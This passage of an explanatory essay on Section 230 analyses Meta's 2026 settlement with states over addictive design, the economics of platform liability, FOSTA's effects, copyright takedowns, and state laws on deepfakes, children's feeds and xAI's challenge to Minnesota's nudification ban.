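News reports differed on the settlement total and the number of states. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) put the maximum at $17.1 billion. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) cited court records and counted 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Associated Press, 2026) also counted 47. The $17 billion figure is evidently rounded, and the other two are less than 2 percent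 apart. Both are maximums, so Meta could pay less. The state counts probably differ because 29 states were parties to the deal in the Oakland case, while the larger number includes states that had filed claims elsewhere.

Gonzalez Rogers pressed the lawyers on the agreement's details and approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Because Meta settled, no appeals court will review how she applied Section 230 to the states' claims. The states gained changes they might not have won at trial, since a company can agree to change features that a judge may have no power to change. The question that troubled Biedscheid therefore doesn't arise in the same way.

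### Can a feed do harm apart from its posts?

The sums in these cases depend on the assumption that a feed can injure people independently of what it shows them, which courts haven't settled. One objection is that an endless feed of dull videos wouldn't keep anyone awake. If people keep scrolling because they like the posts, a lawsuit about scrolling may actually be a lawsuit about the posts.

The objection applies to some harms but not others. Suppose one girl stays up until three every morning watching videos and falls asleep in class. The videos have to interest her, but she would lose the same sleep over cooking as over football. Meta could help without reading any posts, by ending the feed at some point or holding back notifications at night. Now suppose another girl's feed fills with videos about extreme dieting and she develops an eating disorder. She might well have been fine if the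 videos had been about cooking. To protect her, Meta would have to tell dieting videos apart from others, and Section 230 prevents courts from requiring that monitoring.

Contact with predators is harder to classify. An internal Meta document from 2019 reported that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of adult-minor connections that broke Meta's rules. The feature's contribution is unusually clear, and Meta could reduce it by using what it knows about users' ages. But another user commits the abuse, and under *Grindr*, this kind of matching counts as publishing.

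Even when a girl says an endless feed keeps her from sleeping, the law isn't clearly on her side. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Calise* decision, judges must ask where a duty comes from as well as whether it would require monitoring. The monitoring question favors plaintiffs who challenge an endless feed, but the source of the duty is harder for them because deciding how much to print, and when to stop, is an ordinary part of a publisher's job.

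The evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others. A Meta presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent on Instagram, which suggests that a feature can change how much people use an app regardless of what the posts are about. Another, from August 2022, reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers using Instagram over a week showed behavior associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 percent used the app late at night, probably losing sleep.

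The evidence linking heavy use to illness does not separate the effects of posts from those of design. Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for New Mexico, estimated that 21 percent of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Biedscheid found this analysis reasonable, though Meta's experts denied that studies definitively show that social media causes such harm. Ward's estimate covers every platform, and it includes the effects of bullying and upsetting posts as well as infinite scroll. A court can't use it to determine how many of those children would be well if Instagram had kept the same posts but dropped autoplay.

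The state's argument also mixed design with content. CBS News reported that prosecutors wanted to hold Meta responsible for using algorithms to spread material that can be harmful to children. Even if a court considers that use of algorithms a design choice, the claim still depends partly on the material being harmful.

A better test would be to remove one feature from randomly chosen accounts, leave the same posts available, and compare how the users sleep and feel. Even that might understate the harm. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each feature will look weaker when researchers test it alone, because the features affect children in combination.

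Livingstone's point complicates both ways of running these cases. A judge who sorts features one by one, as Gonzalez Rogers did, may exclude part of a harmful combination and leave the jury with a feature that does little by itself. If the jury can consider the whole design, as Kuhl allowed, the damages may include harm from features or posts that Section 230 protects. An instruction to ignore the posts helps only if the evidence lets jurors separate the posts' effects from those of the design. This could matter a great deal in K.G.M.'s appeal, because she blamed the apps both for compulsive use, which may have little to do with any particular post, and for how she saw her body, which is harder to separate from the pictures she looked at.

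## How the protection changes what platforms have reason to do

Companies decide what to host, and how carefully to check it, partly by estimating what lawsuits could cost them. When Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay the states up to about $17 billion, other companies that run social media feeds gained information for those estimates. Section 230 makes the estimates much lower for claims about third-party content, and the policy debate over the statute is largely about how companies respond.

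### What a post earns and what it might cost

A service run only for profit will host a post if the post's expected revenue exceeds its expected legal cost, which is the chance that the post leads to a lawsuit multiplied by the cost of the lawsuit.

A hypothetical site earns 2 cents from an average post by showing advertisements next to it, and one post in 10 million leads to a lawsuit. If Section 230 lets the site win a motion to dismiss for $80,000, the expected cost is 0.8 cents a post, and the site keeps 1.2 cents. If the site has to fight the case through discovery for $500,000, the expected cost is 5 cents a post, and the site loses 3 cents. These figures cover only the site's own defense, so it loses that money even if it wins every case. The site breaks even when a lawsuit costs $200,000.

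Engine's *Primer* estimates these costs. Engine, a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, interviewed lawyers who had worked on lawsuits over users' posts. The last column applies their figures to the invented site.

| Where the dispute ends | Engine's estimate | Expected cost per post |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a threatening letter | Up to $3,000 or more | 0.03 cents |
| Motion to dismiss | $15,000 to $80,000 | 0.15 to 0.8 cents |
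| Early motion for summary judgment | $15,000 to $150,000 or more | 0.15 to 1.5 cents |
| Through discovery | $100,000 to $500,000 or more | 1 to 5 cents |

The example uses the top of Engine's ranges. At the bottom, a case that goes through discovery costs $100,000, or 1 cent a post, and the site could keep operating without early dismissal. Most of the lawyers could only guess at the cost of discovery, so it's hard to know which end is more realistic. The number of lawsuits is even harder to predict. People seldom pay a lawyer to bring a claim that Section 230 will defeat, so weakening the protection would probably attract more claims. If lawsuits became five times as common, even the low-end cost would rise to 5 cents a post.

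Averages also hide the most important decision, whether to remove a post after a complaint. Suppose one complaint in 1,000 leads to a lawsuit. The expected cost of leaving such a post up is then $80 with early dismissal and $500 without it, while the post still earns 2 cents. A company that considered only that post's cost and revenue would delete it either way. A company might still keep it because users would abandon a review site that removed every bad review on request, or because it knows that most people with hopeless claims won't sue. Section 230 therefore probably protects posts as much by discouraging lawsuits as by shortening them.

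Reading every post to avoid legal costs would be expensive. A reviewer who earns $18 an hour and spends 20 seconds on each post costs 10 cents a post, five times what the post brings in. A site with higher legal costs would rather use a crude software filter, delete whatever people complained about, or close its comment section.

### Harm that costs the company nothing

This calculation leaves out the person the post harms. If a false review costs a dentist $50,000 in lost business, the site's profits don't change, so it has no financial reason to spend even $100 to prevent this. Critics of Section 230, including the law professors Danielle Citron, Mary Anne Franks and Olivier Sylvain and the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, have argued that a company in this position will take too little care. It may even profit if the harmful material attracts attention or the wrongdoer is a paying customer.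 Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economic defenses of Section 230's broad protection are out of date because they overlook both the automated tools that now make monitoring feasible and platforms' financial reasons to tolerate bad actors.

Internal Meta documents about scam advertising support the critics. Reuters described them in November and December 2025 in articles that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95 percent certain they were committing fraud, and it charged other likely scammers higher prices.

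Some of the documents compare revenue with legal cost much as the invented site does. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a celebrity. A document from November 2024 noted that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." Another anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. A third said that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million.

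Meta compared its revenue with regulators' fines, not with claims by the people who lost money. Section 230 is probably part of the reason, since the buyers in *Calise* could not sue Meta for negligence over fraudulent ads and had to base their claims on the company's contractual promises.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He said the 10 percent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he didn't supply a better number. He also said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

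Meta was able to reduce scam advertising when it assigned a team to do so. Ads for scams and other banned content made up about 19 percent of its advertising revenue from China until the team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

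Still, Section 230 can't be the whole explanation. Google has the same protection, yet an internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that scammers found it easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Section 230 isn't the law in Britain, where a regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 percent of all payment-related scam losses in 2023. If Congress repealed the statute, Meta would also have to expect costs from private lawsuits, but someone who has lost $50 won't hire a lawyer, so those costs would depend heavily on whether victims could sue as a group.

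### How much a platform should pay

Hua and Spier's *Holding Platforms Liable* (2024) uses a formal model to work out when making a platform pay for harm improves matters, and how much it should pay. In the model, advertisers can reach users who haven't agreed to each contact, as on Facebook. Harmful advertisers gain more from each contact than safe ones do, but cause more harm than they gain. The platform can't tell the two apart at first. It can raise the price it charges all advertisers, or pay for auditing, which catches more of the harmful ones the more it spends.

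With some invented numbers, suppose a safe advertiser gains $10 from each contact with a user and never does any harm. A scammer gains $15, and half of its contacts cost the user $100, so the average harm is $50. Scammers vanish before anyone can sue them. The platform charges $10, since a higher price would drive out the safe advertisers before the scammers. Its incentives then depend on what it must pay for each injury:

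- If it pays nothing, it earns $10 from each scam contact and spends nothing on auditing. Society loses $35 each time, the $50 harm minus the scammer's $15 gain.
- If it pays $20 per injury, its expected cost is $10 per scam contact, which cancels out the fee. Any smaller award has no effect on its behavior.
- If it pays $90 per injury, it loses $35 on each scam contact. This equals society's loss, so the platform spends the right amount on auditing.
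- If it pays the full $100, it loses $40 and spends too much.

In the model's notation, the best award against the platform when price alone can't deter harmful advertisers is

w*ₚ = d − wₛ − (1 − θg/θb)(ŵ − wₛ).

Here d is the harm, wₛ is what the advertiser itself pays, and θg and θb are the chances that a safe advertiser and a harmful one, respectively, will cause an injury. The threshold ŵ is the level of advertiser liability at which both types would gain equally from joining. It is $10 in the example, which gives an award of $90.

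In the model, the platform should pay less than the full harm only because a scammer's profit counts as a benefit to society. When the platform blocks a scammer, it ignores the $5 the scammer would have kept after paying the fee. Readers who give a fraudster's profit no weight have little reason to limit the platform's payment to $90. The second step in the example is more convincing and fits Meta's documents well, since a company has no reason to change if the penalty is smaller than the revenue from the conduct being punished.

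Hua and Spier also find that platform liability is unnecessary if wrongdoers can pay for all the harm they cause. This bears on a common defense of Section 230, that victims can still sue whoever wrote the post. Families of Sandy Hook school-shooting victims sued the broadcaster Alex Jones for spreading the lie that the shooting was a hoax, and won more than a billion dollars. But Jones filed for bankruptcy and had avoided paying them as of October 2025, according to the podcaster Brian Reed, whom Mike Masnick quotes and criticizes in Techdirt's *Before Advocating To Repeal Section 230, It Helps To First Understand* (2025). Other wrongdoers are anonymous or abroad.

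The case for liability is weaker for online marketplaces, where buyers choose each purchase. If buyers can see how well a platform checks its sellers and take all the possible harm into account, they will pay less on a careless platform, which gives it a reason to be careful. But children and people who underestimate risks don't take all the harm into account, and buyers rarely know how much checking a platform does.

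The model fits paid advertisements better than ordinary posts. In one extension, the platform sometimes blocks safe advertisers by mistake, and the best level of liability is the same as or higher than it would be without those mistakes. This is because the platform loses a fee whenever it blocks a safe advertiser, so it is already reluctant to audit. The argument depends on the platform's price capturing everything that a safe advertiser gains. A site that earns 2 cents from an honest review collects almost none of the review's value to readers, so it loses very little by deleting it.

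The basic model also assumes that lawsuits cost nothing. Hua and Spier acknowledge that if litigation costs more than the improvement in safety is worth, lower liability or none may be better.

### Why defenders expect too much deletion

The difference between what a post earns a platform and what it is worth to readers is central to the defense of Section 230. Goldman, Masnick and Jeff Kosseff, the author of a history of the statute, are among its best-known defenders. They expect liability to make services remove lawful speech, to favor large companies over small ones, and in some forms to discourage moderation.

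The first prediction, which Judge Wilkinson made in *Zeran*, is that sites facing liability once notified would remove posts whether or not they were defamatory. The difference in potential losses supports this: a site loses 2 cents by deleting a true review after a complaint, but may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars by keeping a false one. After the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's early appeal, Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that without early dismissal "the mere threat of litigation" would make many websites remove content.

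The second prediction is about fixed costs. Meta took in about $90 billion in the first half of 2025, or $500,000 roughly every minute and a half. A bill that size could close a startup. According to Engine, startups that face a trial usually settle, even when they would probably win. Engine's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that removing the protection without an agreed replacement risked exposing startups to "ruinous litigation" (Tummarello, 2024). Engine has an interest in saying this, but its members do have less money for lawyers. But plaintiffs prefer defendants who can pay, and Meta shows far more posts to far more people, so large companies would face more and bigger lawsuits, even if they could survive each one more easily.

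Whether liability discourages moderation depends on what triggers the liability. If a service is liable only for posts it knows about, it has a reason not to look, which was Prodigy's problem. Hua and Spier cite other economists' finding that Europe's rules, which protect platforms unaware of illegal content, create "perverse incentives for platforms not to monitor online activity." A service that is liable whether or not it knows about a post has a reason to look, but also to delete anything doubtful. A rule requiring reasonable care would reward honest efforts to moderate, but a judge usually can't tell from a complaint whether a company was careful, so such cases would often go through discovery.

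Each side describes a real incentive. Arithmetic alone can't show which is stronger, but the US has tried two narrower forms of liability for what users post.

### What happened after FOSTA

FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, became law on April 11, 2018. It removed Section 230 protection from some sex-trafficking claims and made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or acts in reckless disregard of the fact that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Victims of these more serious offenses can sue for damages.

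Services reacted before anyone had brought a case under the law. On March 23, two days after the bill passed the Senate, Craigslist closed the personals section of its US site. Commercial sex ads dominated the section, but people also used it to look for dates. The Erotic Review, where customers reviewed sex workers, blocked American visitors until December 2019. Some other sites stayed open and tightened their rules against advertising minors. Defenders of Section 230 had predicted closures like Craigslist's, while critics could cite the stricter rules as the extra care they wanted.

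The closure of Backpage, the largest site for such ads, is harder to attribute to FOSTA. The Department of Justice seized the site on April 6, five days before the president signed the bill, and Section 230 had never barred federal criminal prosecutions.

Prosecutors seldom charged the crime that FOSTA created. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found at least 11 federal criminal cases against operators of commercial sex sites from 2014 through 2020, only one of them under FOSTA's new provision. Justice Department officials said that the law was new and that older statutes, such as those on racketeering and money laundering, worked well. As of March 2021, no court had awarded damages under the provision, and a judge had dismissed the one lawsuit that sought them. A GAO official, Gretta Goodwin, told Filter's *Federal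 Watchdog* that it might be premature to conclude that the law was of little use. The finding on damages also leaves out lawsuits under older trafficking law that Section 230 might have blocked before 2018.

GAO also found that after April 2018 many operators moved their sites overseas, where US investigators have more trouble getting evidence. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, and according to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau became much less able to find victims and traffickers after the site closed. Because Backpage's seizure and the new law came five days apart, GAO could not tell which had caused these changes.

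Opponents of FOSTA had warned that sex workers would be in more danger if they lost the sites they used to screen clients. Research on an earlier period gave this warning some support. Craigslist had opened its erotic services section in different cities at different times. Using these differences in timing, Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024) estimated in *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* that the section reduced killings of women by 12 to 18 percent and reported rapes by 7 to 9 percent, perhaps because sex workers moved indoors and chose their clients more carefully. *Negotiated Safety?* found that Backpage was also associated with fewer killings of women.

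But violence did not measurably rise when the sites closed. Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared 153 cities by how heavily people had advertised on Backpage and Craigslist beforehand, since any effect of the closures should have been largest where the sites had been busiest. They found no measurable effect on prostitution arrests, recorded trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women. Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, notes that their estimates included a 2.5 percent fall in trafficking cases and a 5.7 percent rise in prostitution arrests, but neither was statistically significant.

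The likely reason is that the ads moved to other sites, which within six months had gained nearly as many ads and visitors as the two closed sites had lost. About three-quarters of the increase went to sites outside US jurisdiction. The results are therefore compatible, since online advertising could make sex work safer even if closing two websites did not stop the advertising for long. But both studies used citywide counts of killings and rapes, which could easily miss harm to a small group.

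Evidence from sex workers is more worrying but less rigorous. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* cites a survey by COYOTE RI, a sex workers' rights group, in which 11 percent of participants who had never worked on the street said they started doing so after FOSTA. The figure was 17 percent among trafficking survivors. The survey can't show how many would have started anyway. *440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong* (Majic, Ditmore and Li, 2024) cites several studies in which sex workers lost places to screen clients and talk to one another.

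Some evidence also suggests that FOSTA did what Congress wanted. In a preliminary draft, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues looked at prices instead of recorded crimes. They reasoned that if fewer minors were for sale, the price for the youngest people would rise. Prices for the youngest group rose by 7 to 17 percent relative to others. But the review site they used didn't allow anyone to list an age under 18, so they had to infer who might be a minor, and only about 400 of their 4,730 observations were in the youngest group. A price rise could also mean that sellers wanted more money for taking a greater legal risk. The result gives some reason to think FOSTA achieved something, but it is weaker evidence than a count of victims would be.

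### Copyright complaints and their error rate

Section 230 doesn't apply to copyright, so since 1998 services have had a duty to respond to copyright complaints, much like the one Judge Wilkinson warned against in *Zeran*. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives them a "safe harbor," or conditional protection. As *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes the process, a copyright owner notifies the platform of an infringement, and the platform takes the material down and keeps its protection. The platform doesn't have to search for infringements itself. A user whose upload is removed can send a counter-notice, and the platform can then restore the material after about two weeks unless the copyright owner has sued.

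Google Search received 734 notices in the first few years after it began recording them in March 2002, according to 2006 research summarized by CREATe, a copyright research center. In six months of 2013 it received 108 million requests. Karaganis and Urban (2015), in *The rise of the robo notice*, checked a representative sample of about 1,800 of these by hand. Film and music companies and their contractors use software to send most such requests, and Google uses software to process them, so often no person looks at the material.

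About 28 percent of the takedown requests were questionable, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. Google was acting on 97.5 percent of requests when the full study came out in 2016. If it acted on the same share in 2013, it must have granted at least nine in ten of the questionable ones, even if every request it refused was questionable. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017) found mistakes in requests sent by people as well as by software. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that people made more errors on average.

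This is the best evidence for the defenders' claim that complaints lead to over-removal. But a questionable request can still be valid, since a notice can describe a film badly and still point to a pirated copy. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample consists mainly of notices sent to Google, so the percentage may not hold for other services. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) cautions that many studies of over-removal come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and that there is little data on how often services ignore valid complaints.

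The error rate for defamation could be higher or lower than for copyright. Copyright owners can win up to $150,000 for each work without proving that they lost anything, which gives platforms an unusually strong reason to comply. But defamation complaints are harder to check, because software can compare a video with a film but can't find out whether a dentist reused needles. There would probably be far fewer of them, since no industry has a catalog of libels to search for, and a service with fewer complaints can spend longer on each. Copyright liability also hasn't stopped companies from hosting what users upload. YouTube, for example, grew into one of the world's largest websites under section 512.

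Neither FOSTA nor copyright law shows what would happen if Congress repealed Section 230. FOSTA dealt with a trade that was already illegal in most of the country, and the seizure of Backpage obscured the law's effects. Copyright law gives a service a fixed procedure that protects it from liability, whereas repeal would leave it to guess how each state's courts would treat defamation, negligence and other claims, and how far the First Amendment would limit them. The disagreement between federal appeals courts over recommendations isn't a good comparison either, because an app can run the same software in Philadelphia and San Francisco even if only one of the local courts would hold it liable.

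### Moderation that no law requires

Platforms remove a lot of material that they could lawfully host, including insults, nudity and spam. Legal liability can't explain these removals, and Section 230 permits moderation without requiring it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an economic reading, in which platforms govern content "to the level that advertisers and reputation demand." Prodigy screened for swearing before Section 230 existed, because families were paying for a clean service.

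That pressure is uneven. According to the Reuters reports, Meta told its staff in 2022 to concentrate on scammers posing as celebrities and major brands, whose complaints could reduce its engagement and revenue. It classified scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem. Ordinary users had less influence. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of those reports.

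Users can leave, but one ignored report won't make most of them give up an app that all their friends use. People harmed by a post may have even less leverage. Cecilia Barnes could hardly have made Yahoo remove the fake profiles her ex-boyfriend made by threatening to leave. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) lists business incentives among the obstacles to good moderation, because a focus on short-term costs gets in the way of long-term gains.

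Market pressure works best when safety measures cost platforms little. When Meta began charging suspected scammers more to advertise, scam reports fell in its tests and revenue dropped only slightly, because the higher prices made up for some of the lost ads. Banning those advertisers would have protected users better, but Meta would also have lost the money they paid at the higher prices.

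## How Section 230 limits state and federal regulation

If a state fined Meta for every scam advertisement it showed, Meta could avoid the fines only by checking what its advertisers wrote. Section 230 would therefore probably block the law, even though the Constitution doesn't protect fraud. Congress could impose the same fine, because it can override its own earlier statute.

### Preemption and the First Amendment

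Subsection (e)(3), which Meta cited in its failed appeal, bars any "cause of action" or "liability" under a state or local law inconsistent with Section 230. This preemption applies to older, general laws as well as new laws written for the internet. Kenneth Zeran's claim against AOL, for example, relied on ordinary negligence law, and Section 230 barred it.

The First Amendment is a separate limit on both Congress and the states. Judges usually first ask whether a law restricts speech because of its content. If it does, they generally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. A law that limits speech without regard to content usually gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Defamation,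 fraud, obscenity and child sexual abuse material get little or no protection.

Section 230 preempts a state law that is inconsistent with it, even if the state proves that the harm the law addresses is serious or that the law is carefully drafted.

Four questions give a rough prediction for any proposed rule:

1. Does it make a service liable for third-party content? If it covers only the service's own statements or conduct, Section 230 probably doesn't apply.
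2. Does it require the service to monitor or remove posts? If the service can comply without doing either, the rule has a much better chance.
3. Is it a state or a federal rule? Section 230 preempts an inconsistent state rule, but Congress can make an exception.
4. Does it restrict speech? If so, it has to satisfy the First Amendment, whoever passed it.

Here is how some invented state laws would probably fare:

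| State law | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must remove dieting videos that parents report. | Blocks it. Users supply the videos, and platforms would have to remove them. | Probably blocks it, because most of the videos are lawful. |
| Platforms must remove posts they know to be libelous. | Blocks it, for the same reason. | Probably allows it. |
| Platforms may not send minors notifications after midnight. | Probably allows it, since no one has to review any posts. | Probably allows it, since the rule applies whatever the notification is about. |
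| Platforms may not mislead customers about safety. | Allows it. The statements are the platform's own. | Allows it. States can punish misleading commercial claims. |

Of the four laws, only the one on libelous posts depends on Section 230 for its outcome. The First Amendment would probably block the law on dieting videos even without Section 230, and neither is likely to block the other two laws.

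### Two California laws on election deepfakes

In September 2024 California enacted two laws against political deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video. AB 2655 required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). AB 2839 restricted the people who distributed such material. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies as Mr. Reagan, challenged the laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The satire site The Babylon Bee, Elon Musk's X and the video platform Rumble joined the challenge.

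Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. AB 2655 failed the first three questions above because users supplied the deepfakes, the law required platforms to find and remove them, and it was a state law. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported that Mendez announced from the bench that "no parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged."

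The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble, and declares that applying the law to any interactive computer service would violate Section 230. Judge Mendez cited (c)(1), (e)(3), and the clause that protects makers of filtering tools, but he didn't explain in the order why that last clause mattered. He didn't rule on the companies' First Amendment claims.

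Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He accepted that deepfakes pose significant risks to elections, but wrote that California "cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). The same reasoning would apply to much of AB 2655, since forcing a platform to delete a political parody suppresses it as effectively as banning people from posting it. The First Amendment would therefore probably have protected any speech that Section 230 did, but Section 230 gave the platforms a simpler way to win.

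California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655. X replied that the law would create a "government-imposed system for regulating certain political content," according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Even if Bonta wins on Section 230, the trial court would still have to consider the First Amendment claims.

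The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling against Meta may help X in its dispute with California over AB 2655. That law let candidates and officials seek court orders against platforms, not damages, so California can argue that it imposed no "liability." But in rejecting Meta's appeal, Judge Nguyen suggested that the words "cause of action" in Section 230(e)(3) might cover that kind of lawsuit.

### Feeds, age checks and warnings

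California's SB 976 restricts feeds that use personal data to choose posts for children, unless a parent consents, and limits when companies can send children notifications. NetChoice, a trade association for large internet companies, challenged it under the First Amendment. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the law take effect while the case continued (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children*, 2025). But it blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts from children by default, because it considered that a restriction on content.

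It is unclear whether Section 230 preempts a law like SB 976. The Ninth Circuit treats recommending posts as publishing, which favors the platforms. But a platform could comply by showing children posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order, without reading any of them, which weighs against preemption. Companies could still raise Section 230 if their First Amendment arguments fail, though judges could use *Calise* to rule either way.

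NetChoice used Section 230 against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which regulates how online services treat children and their data, but didn't rely on it heavily. The argument takes up about one page of the more than 70 in its Ninth Circuit brief (NetChoice, 2025), after its constitutional claims and another based on a federal children's privacy law. NetChoice also limited the argument to provisions that regulate how services moderate third-party content.

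Judge Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on age checks suggests that they raise even fewer problems under Section 230. The constitutional question is harder, since adults may have to identify themselves before they can read or post. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. The decision doesn't settle whether age checks are constitutional for social media, where most posts are lawful for children to see.

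States have also tried to require warnings. In April 2026, NetChoice sued Minnesota over a requirement that social media platforms display mental-health warnings, arguing that it violates the First Amendment (NetChoice, 2026). Companies can comply without altering or removing users' posts, but they must display a message they may not believe.

### xAI's lawsuit over "nudify" tools

Nudification tools use generative AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. In February 2026 three Minnesota women told state legislators that a man they trusted had made such images of them and dozens of others. Minnesota banned the tools in May, with one legislator voting against. The law bars website operators and software developers from letting people create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph didn't show. The state can seek fines of up to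 $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue.

The ban covers Grok Imagine, an image generator made by Musk's company xAI. Supporters of the bill cited a study estimating that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days after xAI added an image-editing feature, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Judge Donovan Frank refused on September 4 to suspend the law. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, but found that xAI had waited too long to sue, as reported in MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He also ruled that xAI hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm,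 meaning harm that money couldn't later repair.

But in the latest ruling, on October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The Eighth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Minnesota and several neighboring states. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to suspend Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes, in another case Kohls brought, because the challengers hadn't shown irreparable harm. The xAI order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear why xAI succeeded when the earlier challengers didn't.

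In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office responds to xAI's First Amendment arguments. xAI made no argument under Section 230. X, another Musk company, did when it sued over the state's election-deepfake law in 2025, asking the judge to find that Section 230 overrode the law, as reported in The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025).

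One plausible reason for the difference is that X hosts deepfakes that users upload, while Grok makes the images itself. To use Section 230, xAI would have to persuade a judge that the images are third-party content. Minnesota's own brief would help it do so. Attorney General Keith Ellison argues that Grok Imagine merely helps users create images, so xAI isn't speaking and has no First Amendment rights at stake. To support this, he quotes *Dyroff*, a Section 230 decision in a website's favor. But he also argues that the software works so automatically that the user's artistic contribution is "irrelevant," which suggests that the user isn't the author either.

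Ellison could reconcile these arguments by treating Grok Imagine as a dangerous product, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Snapchat's speed filter. But the state should be careful about how much authorship it assigns to users, in case xAI later invokes Section 230.

xAI's main constitutional argument is that the law covers too much. It gives the example of a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. Ellison replies that someone could make the picture in Photoshop, and that the law covers only images realistic enough to convince a reasonable person, so parody is exempt. The Photoshop reply is the weaker of the two, because it concedes that the law can stop people from using the easiest tool to make lawful satire.

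xAI is on firmer ground with satire than with Grok's worst output. The First Amendment doesn't protect sexual images of real children, and since *Moody* a company that attacks a whole law has had to show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its valid ones. xAI also argues that the state could rely on less restrictive laws, including a new federal one that requires platforms to remove intimate images. Ellison answers that such laws help only after someone has found the image, and that the harm begins when the software creates it.

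### A federal removal duty

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Section 230 has never restricted federal prosecutions, so the Act's criminal provision needed no exception to it.

The act also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of receiving a signed request from a person who appears in it. The request must identify the image and state that the person didn't consent to its publication. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. They had a year to set up a process for handling requests. Since May 19, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission has been able to treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice, with penalties that can exceed $50,000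 per violation. Victims can't sue the platform under this part of the act.

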